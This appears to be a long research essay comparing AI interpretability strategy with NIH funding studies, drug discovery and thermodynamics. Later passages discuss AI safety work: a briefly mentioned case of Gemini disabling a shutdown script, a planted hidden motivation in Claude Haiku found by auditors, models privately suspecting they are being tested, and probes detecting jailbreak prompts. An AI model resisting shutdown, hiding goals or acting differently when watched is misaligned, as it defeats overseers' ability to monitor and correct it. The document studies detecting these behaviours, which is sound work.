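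So at NIH, a reviewer who favoured applied proposals would have gained nothing by this measure. But the agency exists to improve health, and even its basic grants go to biologists working near a known use. A lawyer or patent examiner may also have added the citation, and a citation doesn't show whether the invention would have happened anyway. For interpretability, patents are a poor guide because researchers mostly publish their methods openly. A comparable study would start from the decisions in AI companies' system cards (the safety documents they publish with a new model) and work out which earlier papers those decisions relied on.

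### Natural experiments with public money

To learn whether research causes patents, researchers have to compare similar fields that received different amounts of money for an unrelated reason. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) found such a reason in NIH's procedures. Committees organised by scientific topic rank the applications, while institutes organised mostly by disease fund them. Each committee ranks applications only against the others it reviews, so equally promising areas can end up with different budgets. An extra $10 million produced a net increase of 2.7 patents by private firms. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

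In 2025, after the White House proposed cutting NIH's budget by nearly 40%, Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Matthew Clancy asked in *Science* what would have happened if the agency had always been that much smaller. They used old review scores to identify the grants that NIH would not have funded, then checked whether patents on newer drugs cited papers from those grants. More than half of the small-molecule drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 had patents that did. For roughly 12% of the drugs, at least a quarter of the cited papers came from those grants. The 12% is a better guide to dependence than the share with any citation, since one citation in a long list may be incidental. Even so, these drugs might have been developed without the grants, because another funder might have paid for the research.

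The grants at risk were the ones reviewers had rated lowest among those funded, yet many still contributed to drugs. A more selective funder that cut the bottom 40% would apparently lose useful work.

Economists have also estimated returns for whole economies. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 76 large American firms and in 1991 put the annual return to society from academic research at 28%. As he pointed out, this was the return on the entire investment, which can differ a great deal from the return on one more dollar. Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) give a simple formula for the average return on all innovation spending. Imagine that a country skips research for one year, and that its income then stays lower by one year's growth for ever. Let g be the growth rate, r the discount rate and s the share of income spent on research and development. The loss is worth g/r of a year's income and the saving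 is s, so

benefit per dollar = g / (r × s)

If income per person grows 1.8% a year, the discount rate is 5% and research and development spending is 2.7% of income, each dollar spent returns about $13. A ten-year delay in the benefits reduces this to about $8. The formula assumes that research and development causes all of the growth, which is generous.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens avoid this assumption by using changes in federal research budgets since the Second World War that were unrelated to the state of the economy. They estimate returns of roughly 140% to 210% for non-defence research and find no comparable effect for defence research. The productivity gains took about eight years or more to appear.

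These large numbers are a good argument for public research. They are much less useful for dividing a fixed interpretability budget, because they combine research with and without a stated use. An AI safety funder also wants a benefit that productivity does not measure.

### Giving researchers time and room to fail

The best evidence on schedules comes from Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), who compared two ways of funding elite American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints people for five years, lets them change direction, and usually renews them at least once even when early results are poor. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project over three to five years, and the agency is less forgiving at renewal. They compared 73 Hughes investigators with similar scientists who had won early-career prizes and depended mainly on NIH funding.

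The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. This pattern is consistent with people taking bigger risks when they have more security.

The institute does not choose its investigators at random, so it may have selected for talent that the comparison did not account for. Its appointments are also generous, and the money could explain part of the effect. The study provides little evidence about research with no practical aim, since a Hughes investigator may well be working on a disease. The results support patience with scientists who have already done excellent work, which is a narrower policy than funding curiosity-driven research in general.

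### Ngo's objection and the DeepMind team's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objects to how the DeepMind team chooses projects. In a comment on the team's essay, he argues that asking about theories of change, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science. A theory of change is an account of how work will lead to the desired result. Ngo says it is nearly impossible to give one in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world.

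In the discussion that followed, Ngo distinguished engineering-type work, which might reduce risk, from science-type work, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He worries that pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering and may drift into gathering evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from engineering-type work, broadly defined to include a lot of academic science. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

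Nanda, Smith and colleagues accept part of Ngo's case. They say basic science may have heavier tails, meaning that a few undirected discoveries are worth more than everything else together. They want some of the field to do curiosity-driven research, but disagree among themselves about how much. Their argument is about what the next researcher should work on. Many people enter interpretability because they find the puzzles beautiful, so the team expects curiosity-driven work to attract more people than its value justifies.

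To limit the cost of exploration, the team uses a time-boxing rule:

1. Fix the length of the exploration in advance. The team aims for two weeks, and allows longer where experiments are slow, as with new network architectures.
2. Follow curiosity freely, but stop every few days to ask what the main idea is.
3. At the end, try to show that the insight helps with a proxy task. The researcher can choose the task afterwards, and it may simply be a prediction that could turn out false.
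4. If no task fits, extend once, again for a fixed time. After that, drop the thread.

Ngo's examples have the same flaw as the tracing studies, because he chose Newton and Darwin knowing that they had succeeded. In a passage that Buck quotes, Flexner admits that the waste in free inquiry "looks prodigious", but says it is nothing beside the benefits of bacteriology. He may have been right about bacteriology, but to apply his argument to another field, a funder would need to know how many curious people found nothing. Results also depend on what researchers start with. Newton had Kepler's laws of planetary motion, precise regularities that nobody had explained, and Darwin had his specimens and the experience of animal breeders. Interpretability researchers have some regularities to explain, but few as exact as Kepler's.

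The NIH studies support Ngo on one point. If half the patents appear in a different disease area, a project's stated use is a poor guide to where it will help, and a detailed theory of change for each project is less valuable than it seems. But NIH funded that research with particular diseases in mind, so researchers can evidently have a purpose and still make discoveries they did not plan.

The DeepMind team's claim that curiosity is over-represented is harder to test. None of these studies compares the effect of adding one curiosity-driven researcher with that of adding one pragmatic researcher, in interpretability or any other field. The team admits that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Its best evidence for the claim is its own slow start with SAEs.

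The team's two-week limit applies to an idea, whereas the Hughes institute's five-year term applies to a person, so comparing their lengths is a little unfair. A Hughes investigator can drop a bad idea after two weeks and keep the job. In his theoretical work on motivating innovation, Manso recommends combining tolerance for early failure, job security and timely feedback. An interpretability laboratory could do this by giving people long appointments and checking their ideas often. Two weeks may also be enough for a first answer, because experiments on a language model can take hours where a biologist's might take months.

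The single extension is the questionable part of the rule, because it would end a difficult line of work after about a month unless the researcher could find something to predict. The team makes an exception for Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly to check its work at the end. Nanda, Smith and colleagues regard this five-person group as unusually successful, but advise most readers against making the same exception for themselves. This resembles the Hughes institute's policy of giving the most freedom to people with a track record. For newcomers, the rule seems sensible as long as continuing remains a real option at the check.

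### How much arrives in time

The disagreement also depends on when the results are needed. Take T, the number of years until then, as given. Suppose that a research programme's payoffs arrive with an exponential lag of mean m years, so that each outstanding payoff has the same chance of arriving in any year. The share that arrives within T years is

1 − e^(−T/m)

| Mean lag | Arrives within 5 years | Arrives within 10 years |
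|---|---|---|
| m = 20 years | 22% | 39% |
| m = 3 years | 81% | 96% |

If five years remain, a programme with a 20-year lag has to be worth about 3.7 times as much in total as one with a three-year lag to deliver the same benefit in time. If ten years remain, the factor is about 2.5. A factor of three or four is a modest requirement if the returns to research are as heavy-tailed as Ngo believes. A funder who doubts that they are should prefer the programme with the shorter lag.

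The exponential curve probably overstates the value of slow research, because it assumes that many payoffs arrive early. In TRACES, only 15% of the non-mission events fell in the last ten years before the innovation, compared with the 39% in the table. At 15%, the slow programme would have to be worth more than six times as much. This is only a rough check, since TRACES measured lags backwards from successes. Applied research can be slow too. Sherwin and Isenson found that even highly applied research often took five to ten years to be used in a weapon.

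Interpretability research seems to have found practical uses much faster. Anthropic showed in October 2023 that SAEs could find readable features in a small language model, and two years later its auditors were using SAE features to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2021 work on keys and values led to methods for editing models within about a year. Judging by these examples, a mean lag of three years seems about right, or a little long.

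But this record has Hindsight's problem in an extreme form. Olah and his colleagues began publishing their work on circuits in 2020, so no observed lag can be longer than about six years. If the true mean lag were 20 years, the payoffs that arrived within six years would have an average lag of 2.9 years. If the true mean were three years, that average would be 2.1 years. A handful of examples is too few to distinguish the two cases. The Mary-and-John circuit has gone four years without a practical use, and it may be a failure or a slow success.

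The starting date is also debatable. SAEs build on sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. The lag from that work to the Sonnet audit is 29 years. A funder choosing between new projects should count from the interpretability work, because the older science is already available to everyone. The longer lag is relevant when deciding whether to support the next equivalent of sparse coding.

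A planner can therefore assume three years for projects that adapt existing methods to a known safety problem, but should allow much longer for attempts at a new theory of how networks compute. Someone could get better figures without much expense by listing every interpretability project published in 2021, including the forgotten ones, and recording which had changed a decision about a real model by 2026.

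## Deciding whether a mechanism must be known first: drug discovery

A planner who expects results within about three years is usually betting that researchers can fix a problem before they can explain it. Drug companies have made both this bet and the opposite one for decades, and several teams have counted how many approved drugs came from each approach.

### Two routes to a drug

In phenotypic screening, researchers expose cells or animals that show some aspect of a disease to many compounds and keep the compounds that produce an observable improvement. Chemists then vary the structures of the best compounds and test the new versions. Researchers can do this without knowing why a compound works, and the explanation may come years later or never.

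Researchers at the Belgian company UCB found that the epilepsy drug levetiracetam protected a strain of mice that have seizures when they hear a loud noise. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 1999, but researchers didn't identify the protein it binds to until 2004. That protein sits on the tiny sacs that hold nerve cells' chemical messengers. Ten years later, *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays* (Swinney, 2014) still listed the drug's mechanism of action as unknown.

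Target-based discovery starts from a molecule that seems to drive the disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target in a test tube, refine it, and then test it in cells, animals and people. The standard example is imatinib, a treatment for chronic myeloid leukaemia. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients' leukaemia cells. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, and in the 1980s researchers found that the swap joins two genes, BCR and ABL. The joined gene produces an enzyme that never switches off, so white blood cells keep multiplying. In 1990 researchers put the joined gene into the bone marrow of mice, which developed a similar leukaemia.

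Chemists at Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, took a compound that blocked a different enzyme and modified it until it blocked this one. Brian Druker, a cancer specialist in Oregon, showed that the resulting drug, imatinib, killed leukaemia cells and largely spared healthy ones. In the first clinical trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. When some patients later relapsed, researchers knew to examine the enzyme, where they found mutations that stopped imatinib from working. Companies then designed new drugs that overcame most of these mutations. Gao hopes for the same benefit from understanding neural networks.

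Imatinib worked so well because one abnormal protein drives the disease and healthy cells do not have it. Few diseases are like that. Swinney points out that a target-based project depends on at least three hypotheses:

1. Activity in laboratory tests carries over to patients.
2. The target matters in the human disease.
3. Acting on the target in this particular way produces the response that patients need.

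Phenotypic screening also depends on the first hypothesis, but researchers don't have to guess the other two in advance. If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of being right, a target-based project would succeed one time in eight and a phenotypic project half the time. Researchers can improve the odds of a target-based project by studying the target first, as they did for 30 years before anyone made imatinib.

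### Why the counts of approved drugs disagree

Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, traced the origins of first-in-class drugs, which work through a mechanism that no earlier approved drug used. Among small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from target-based discovery, although the industry was concentrating on targets at the time. Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, came to the opposite conclusion, attributing 78 of 113 drugs to target-based discovery and only 8 to phenotypic screening.

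| | 2011 count | 2014 count |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals covered | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules found from a target | 17 | 45 |
| Biologics, such as antibodies | 25 | 33 |
| Drugs found without a target | 28 | 33 |

A few drugs fit none of these rows. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Eder and colleagues counted biologics as target-based, whereas Swinney and Anthony kept them separate. Counting them as target-based would change the earlier result from 28–17 in favour of phenotypic screening to 42–28 in favour of targets. Eder and colleagues also used "phenotypic screening" only for tests of large numbers of compounds without a target in mind, which excluded 25 drugs that chemists had developed from compounds whose effects they already knew. Without the biologics, and with those 25 drugs counted as phenotypic, their 2014 result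 is 45–33 in favour of targets rather than 78–8.

The longer period explains some of the remaining difference. In the 2014 data, the median time from first idea to approval was 20 years for target-based drugs and 25 years for the others. So a typical drug approved between 1999 and 2008 began in the late 1970s or the 1980s, when the technology for working from targets was just becoming available. All but four of the drugs found without a target began before 1985. This is a good reason not to judge modern methods by the earlier count. It may be relevant that the later count's three authors all worked for Novartis, which sells imatinib.

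Neither team counted failures. Calculating success rates from the 2011 figures would require knowing how many projects of each kind companies had started. If 38% of them were target-based (17 out of 45), the two routes did equally well, and if the share was higher, phenotypic screening did better. Nobody has published a reliable figure for that share, so the counts don't show which route a company should choose.

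Researchers also rarely choose strictly between the two approaches. Of the 48 small-molecule cancer drugs that US regulators approved between 1999 and 2013, only four came entirely from classical phenotypic screening, and many depended on both target-based and phenotypic tests. Even imatinib began with a compound for another enzyme, and Druker's cell experiments showed its promise as a medicine.

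In *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (2023), Arash Sadri reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and concluded that only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs came from target-based tests. But for most of that time, nobody could have run such a test. His better argument is that many drugs supposedly designed for one target also act on others, and that some of their benefit may come from these other effects, which researchers kept because the drug worked in animals or patients.

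Research on genetic evidence comes closer to measuring a success rate because it includes failed projects. A drug target has genetic support if natural variants of the corresponding gene are linked to a higher or lower risk of the disease. For example, people born with a disabled copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and less heart disease, which suggested that blocking its protein would help other people too. In *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success* (2024), Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval as those without. The advantage was greatest in the later trials, which test whether a drug works.

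This comparison covers only target-based programmes, so it doesn't show that starting from a target works better than screening. It does suggest that knowing a mechanism helps much more when there is evidence from people that it causes the disease. The 2011 data on follower drugs fit this. These drugs use an already proven mechanism, so competitors can be confident about the target because a first drug has worked in patients. Of 164 follower drugs, 83 came from target-based programmes and 30 from phenotypic screening.

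### The DeepMind team's test of sparse autoencoders

In interpretability, the phenotypic route is to try prompts, probes and steering on a test and keep whatever works best. The DeepMind team did this when it stopped Gemini from disabling the shutdown script. The target-based route is to first work out how a network produces a behaviour, then choose a method based on that. Anthropic combined the two when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers chose the model's recognition that it was being tested as their target, then tried 14 directions to see which had an effect.

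Researchers based their hopes for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a proposed mechanism. If a model represents concepts as directions, and an SAE recovers those directions, then a classifier that uses only a few SAE features should detect the intended concept rather than rely on accidental correlations in its training data, and so should work better on unfamiliar data. The DeepMind team had spent 2024 improving reconstruction scores, but these could not show whether this was true. In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described a direct test.

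The task was to detect whether a user's prompt had harmful intent, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. For the final test, the team used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks and two ways of making a harmless prompt look harmful that had not appeared in training.

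An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

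The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. On familiar prompts the score fell by at most 0.002. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048, or 0.039 with the further-trained SAE. So the reconstruction had lost information that made almost no difference on familiar prompts but mattered more on unfamiliar ones, where a safety monitor needs it most. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on similar experiments, also warns that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for practical tasks.

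SAEs did help find a mistake in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods detected this kind of flaw about as well as SAEs did.

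Smith and colleagues kept using SAEs for exploration but made research on improving them a lower priority. They say this experiment alone would not have persuaded them to do so, and that poor results elsewhere on steering and on removing knowledge from models also influenced the decision.

As with a failed target-based drug, it is hard to say which hypothesis was wrong. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, the SAE may have learned it badly, or the SAE may have represented accidental clues as neatly as the real concept. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objects that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten an ordinary probe. He would rather test whether people can use the labels, for instance to remove features that ought to be irrelevant. He and his colleagues had removed such features to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without data that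 separated gender from profession. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task too.

Marks is probably right that the experiment provides little evidence about how well SAEs decompose activations. The DeepMind team's decision is still justified, because a funder doesn't need to know why a method keeps performing worse than cheaper ones to stop paying for it.

### Natural language autoencoders

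An SAE feature still needs somebody to label it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published a method in May 2026 that produces text directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. If its attempt is ĥ, the researchers train both copies to reduce the average squared error

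L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report the score 1 − L/V, where V is the error from always guessing the average activation. The two copies first train on summaries of text that another Claude model has written, which gives a score of 0.3–0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

The training target is again reconstruction, but this time the researchers also tested the method on practical problems. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in Russian.

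A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motivation, which showed up in dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with an NLA identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without an NLA, the rate was below 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA improved the auditor's success rate, but at least 85% of attempts still failed.

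To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a couplet that Claude was about to finish with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

The most important use of NLAs so far, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested, is also the hardest to check. On a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the NLAs' descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the rate was higher for tests than for real use and that it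 fell when they made the scenarios more realistic. But the verbaliser is itself a language model, and it would produce the same pattern if it were judging for itself that a scenario looked artificial.

Its developers acknowledge this danger, describing the verbaliser as a black box that might infer things the activation does not contain. Nobody can trace a phrase in the description to a particular part of the activation. NLAs also produce false details, such as a white jacket that the prompt never mentioned. Anthropic advises users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods.

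Critics have focused on the difference between identifying an activation and explaining it, as in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A fingerprint, for example, identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar method that Chalnev developed independently, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, ordinary linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports experiments in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the true answers. Verbalisers and reconstructors trained together in this setting developed private codes, in which the reconstructor depended on false statements.

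So a readout can be useful without providing understanding, and how much this matters depends on the use. In the Russian case, the description was only a lead, which the faulty training data confirmed. Doctors can likewise prescribe levetiracetam without fully understanding its mechanism because trials have shown that it works. But when an auditor reports that a model secretly suspects it is being tested, the description is the main evidence, so its truth matters a great deal.

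### How a bad assay shows itself

A phenotypic screen is only as good as its assay, the laboratory test used to choose which compounds to keep. Swinney reviewed the assays behind the 28 phenotypic drugs in the 2011 count and found that they measured things with a well-established connection to disease, such as seizures, blood cholesterol or the death of bacteria. He adds that most human diseases have no assay that predicts clinical results.

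Even a plausible measurement in patients can mislead doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because people with many extra beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. Doctors learned that the drugs increased deaths only because the trial counted them. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

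The comparison with interpretability is weakest here. A company can test a monitor for today's jailbreaks against real misuse, which is close to a clinical trial. There is no settled equivalent for a future model that might conceal its aims. Developers cannot release a dangerous model to a sample of the public and count the harm. They rely on stand-ins, such as the Haiku model with the hidden motivation, and nobody knows how closely a planted motivation resembles one that arises on its own.

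Researchers can catch some bad assays earlier by including cases where they already know the answer. Levetiracetam had no effect in the two standard tests for epilepsy drugs, in which researchers provoke seizures in normal rodents with an electric shock or a chemical. A company that relied on those tests would have rejected a good drug. In interpretability, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets up a test with known answers, using English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 different phrasings, to tell whether the natural language autoencoder brings out anything the model would not have stated when asked.

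Cases that ought to fail are just as important to include. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes reversing the main claims in an NLA's descriptions one at a time to see whether the reconstruction gets worse. On this evidence, an NLA released for an open model passes the reconstruction test mostly by conveying the gist. If a false description scores nearly as well as a true one, an auditor cannot use the score to decide which claims to believe. A planner should also watch for two warning signs that appeared with SAEs. A score may keep rising for months while nobody can do anything new, or a method that does well on familiar data may fall behind a simpler one on unfamiliar data.

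Developers could partly reproduce a clinical trial by testing an assay on successive new models. Before each release, a team would write down what its assay predicts about the new model's behaviour, and later compare this with what testers and users find. After several releases, the team would see whether the assay predicts anything beyond the model it was developed on. The team would still have little evidence about how the assay performs on a model that differs sharply from all the earlier ones.

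A planner can therefore do without a mechanism when the outcome will be visible soon and a failure would be tolerable, as with most misuse monitors. When the outcome might be visible only after serious harm, evidence about the mechanism has to partly substitute for a trial. The genetic studies suggest what kind of evidence to look for. Variants of PCSK9 were persuasive because they had changed one part of the system in many people long before anyone designed a drug. AI developers keep many versions of a model from different stages of training, and could check whether a proposed mechanism appears and disappears together with the behaviour it is supposed to cause.

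## Choosing the level of description: thermodynamics and statistical mechanics

When a safety problem does call for an explanation, a planner has to decide how detailed it should be. An engineer can describe the steam in a boiler by its pressure and temperature or, in principle, by the position and speed of every molecule. Researchers can likewise describe a neural network by its average error, its features or all of its weights. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, is the best-known case of a simple description that works for a very complicated system. Some researchers now expect a similar theory of neural networks.

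### Carnot's theory before anyone understood heat

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 0.5% of the energy in its fuel into useful work. Engineers improved on it for a century, mostly by trial and error, and began using higher pressures, which were dangerous. In 1817, a boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich killed ten people (Jesse Hoogland, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, talk, 2025). A parliamentary committee then recommended measures that required no theory of heat: safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron.

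Seven years later Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published a short book about the efficiency of engines. He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get out of heat, and whether some other substance would work better than steam. He had many working engines to think about, but his theory of heat was wrong. Like many physicists of the time, he took heat to be a weightless fluid, caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. He thought an engine got work from caloric falling from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, much as a water wheel gets work from falling water.

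Carnot imagined a reversible engine, one that can also run backwards and use work to carry heat from the condenser to the boiler. If another engine got more work from the same flow of heat, part of that work could run the reversible engine backwards and return all the heat to the boiler. Together, the two engines could deliver the remaining work forever without using fuel. Carnot considered this impossible, so he concluded that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures, whatever substance it uses.

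His book got little attention before he died in 1832. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, repaired the argument. James Joule's experiments had shown by then that an engine turns some of its heat into work, so heat is not conserved. Clausius therefore changed one step. A pair of engines coupled in Carnot's way would make heat flow from cold to hot with no other effect, and that never happens. The limit is

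maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

Efficiency is the work obtained divided by the heat taken from the hot source. Th and Tc are the temperatures of the hot and cold sources in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. A boiler at 150 °C (423 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K) limit efficiency to 26%. An engineer who needs more has to widen the gap between the temperatures, because better valves cannot raise the limit.

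Carnot succeeded with a wrong account of heat because his argument depended only on what enters and leaves the engine. His success is a precedent for finding a large-scale theory before anyone knows the mechanism. The precedent applies to interpretability only if a network's behaviour also depends on a few quantities that researchers can measure from outside.

### From molecules to pressure

Between about 1860 and 1877, James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann explained thermodynamics in terms of molecules, and their work grew into statistical mechanics. The simplest example is an ideal gas, whose molecules are tiny and do not attract or repel one another.

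1. Put N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length ℓ. A molecule that hits a wall head-on at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ.
2. It returns to the same wall after a time 2ℓ/vₓ. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mvₓ divided by 2ℓ/vₓ, or mvₓ²/ℓ.
3. Add up all the molecules and divide by the area of the wall, ℓ². The pressure is P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where V = ℓ³ is the volume and the angle brackets mean an average over all the molecules.
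4. The molecules move in all three dimensions and favour none of them, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of the average squared speed ⟨v²⟩. This gives PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩.

Experiments give PV = NkT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The two equations agree if the average energy of motion, ½m⟨v²⟩, equals (3/2)kT. So temperature is a measure of that energy, and the pressure depends on the individual speeds only through the average ⟨v²⟩.

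That average is extremely steady. If N independent molecules each contribute an amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their total has mean Nμ and standard deviation σ√N. The relative fluctuation is

σ√N / (Nμ) = (σ/μ) / √N

If σ and μ are about equal, the fluctuation is about one part in 100 billion for 10²² molecules, the number in less than half a litre of air. For 10⁴ units, roughly the width of a layer in a large language model, it is 1%.

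Boltzmann also explained entropy, which Clausius had defined from measurements of heat and temperature:

S = k ln W

Here S is the entropy, ln is the natural logarithm and W is the number of molecular arrangements that look the same on the large scale. If a gas of N molecules expands into twice the volume, each molecule has twice as many places to be, so W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ and S rises by Nk ln 2. A gas spreads out because nearly all of the arrangements available to it are spread out.

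The derivation of the gas law also shows why the law fails near condensation, as in Olah's example. The derivation ignores the forces between molecules, which matter in a cool, dense gas.

### When a few quantities are enough

A gas can be described with so few quantities for several reasons. Its molecules are nearly identical, so it makes no difference which of them hits the wall. They move nearly independently, so differences in their motion average out. The gas also settles much faster than its container changes. An air molecule collides several billion times a second, while a piston might take a tenth of a second to move.

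The physicist Philip Anderson gave a more general argument for separate levels of description in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. One of his examples is ammonia, a small pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms. It turns inside out tens of billions of times a second, so over time it favours neither direction, and neither do the basic laws. A sugar molecule is far too large to flip like this, and living things make sugars of only one handedness. The laws allow both forms equally, so nobody would deduce from them alone which form a plant makes. Larger systems need their own concepts, and Anderson thought that finding these was as fundamental as finding the basic laws.

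His argument is a good reason not to expect a complete list of a model's weights to explain refusal or deception by itself. It does not show that every complicated system has a simple higher-level description, and it gives no method for finding one.

A network best meets the conditions for averaging before training, when its weights are independent random numbers. Training makes its units specialise and work together, and even a slight correlation between them limits averaging. If every pair of units has a correlation ρ, the relative fluctuation cannot fall below (σ/μ)√ρ, however many units there are. For 10⁴ units, a correlation of 0.01 would raise the relative fluctuation from 1% to about 10%.

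### Large-scale laws for networks

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) argues that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a mathematical theory of training that predicts overall statistics, such as a model's average error. Simon and colleagues expect this theory to solve ten open problems listed in the paper within a decade.

Scaling laws are their best-known evidence. The loss, a measure of a model's average prediction error, falls as a power of the computing effort C:

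loss ≈ a·C⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to trained models. OpenAI researchers measured b at about 0.05 for language models in 2020, which means that ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the size of the network. Nobody can yet reliably calculate b in advance from the data and the architecture, so scaling laws are roughly where the gas laws were before Maxwell. Hoogland adds that particular capabilities are much harder to predict than the overall loss.

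A related law concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the sharpness. A training step with learning rate η moves x to (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments where each step uses the whole training set, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. It stops rising because the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, but theorists do not have a good explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

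The closest counterpart to the ideal gas is a network with infinitely wide layers, where theorists can describe the neurons as a population without tracking each one. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, each weight barely moves during training. These changes add up to a large change in the output, but the activations inside the network stay almost the same, so the network learns no features. Theorists call this the lazy regime and can solve it very accurately. If they make the last layer's starting weights much smaller, the weights have to move further and the network learns features. This is called the rich regime, and it is more realistic but harder to solve, probably because the units no longer behave like independent molecules.

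Infinite-width theory has had one clear practical success. Engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one if they scale the network according to the theory. *Quick Paper Review*, a post on LessWrong, accepts this as the notable exception in a field that has otherwise mostly explained things people already knew. The post argues that engineers could have found the same scaling rules by experiment or with simple toy models. It also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network, let alone auditing one.

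This last objection matters most for safety, and Simon and colleagues partly concede it. They compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They expect to support interpretability by working out when its assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features are directions. A funder should judge learning mechanics by whether it does this, since better learning rates mainly help developers train models more cheaply.

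### Free energy and phase changes in training

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals more directly with what a network has learned. It starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The learning coefficient λ measures how much freedom the weights have around a solution. As ε gets smaller, the volume of settings around the solution whose loss is within ε of the best nearby value shrinks roughly like ε^λ.
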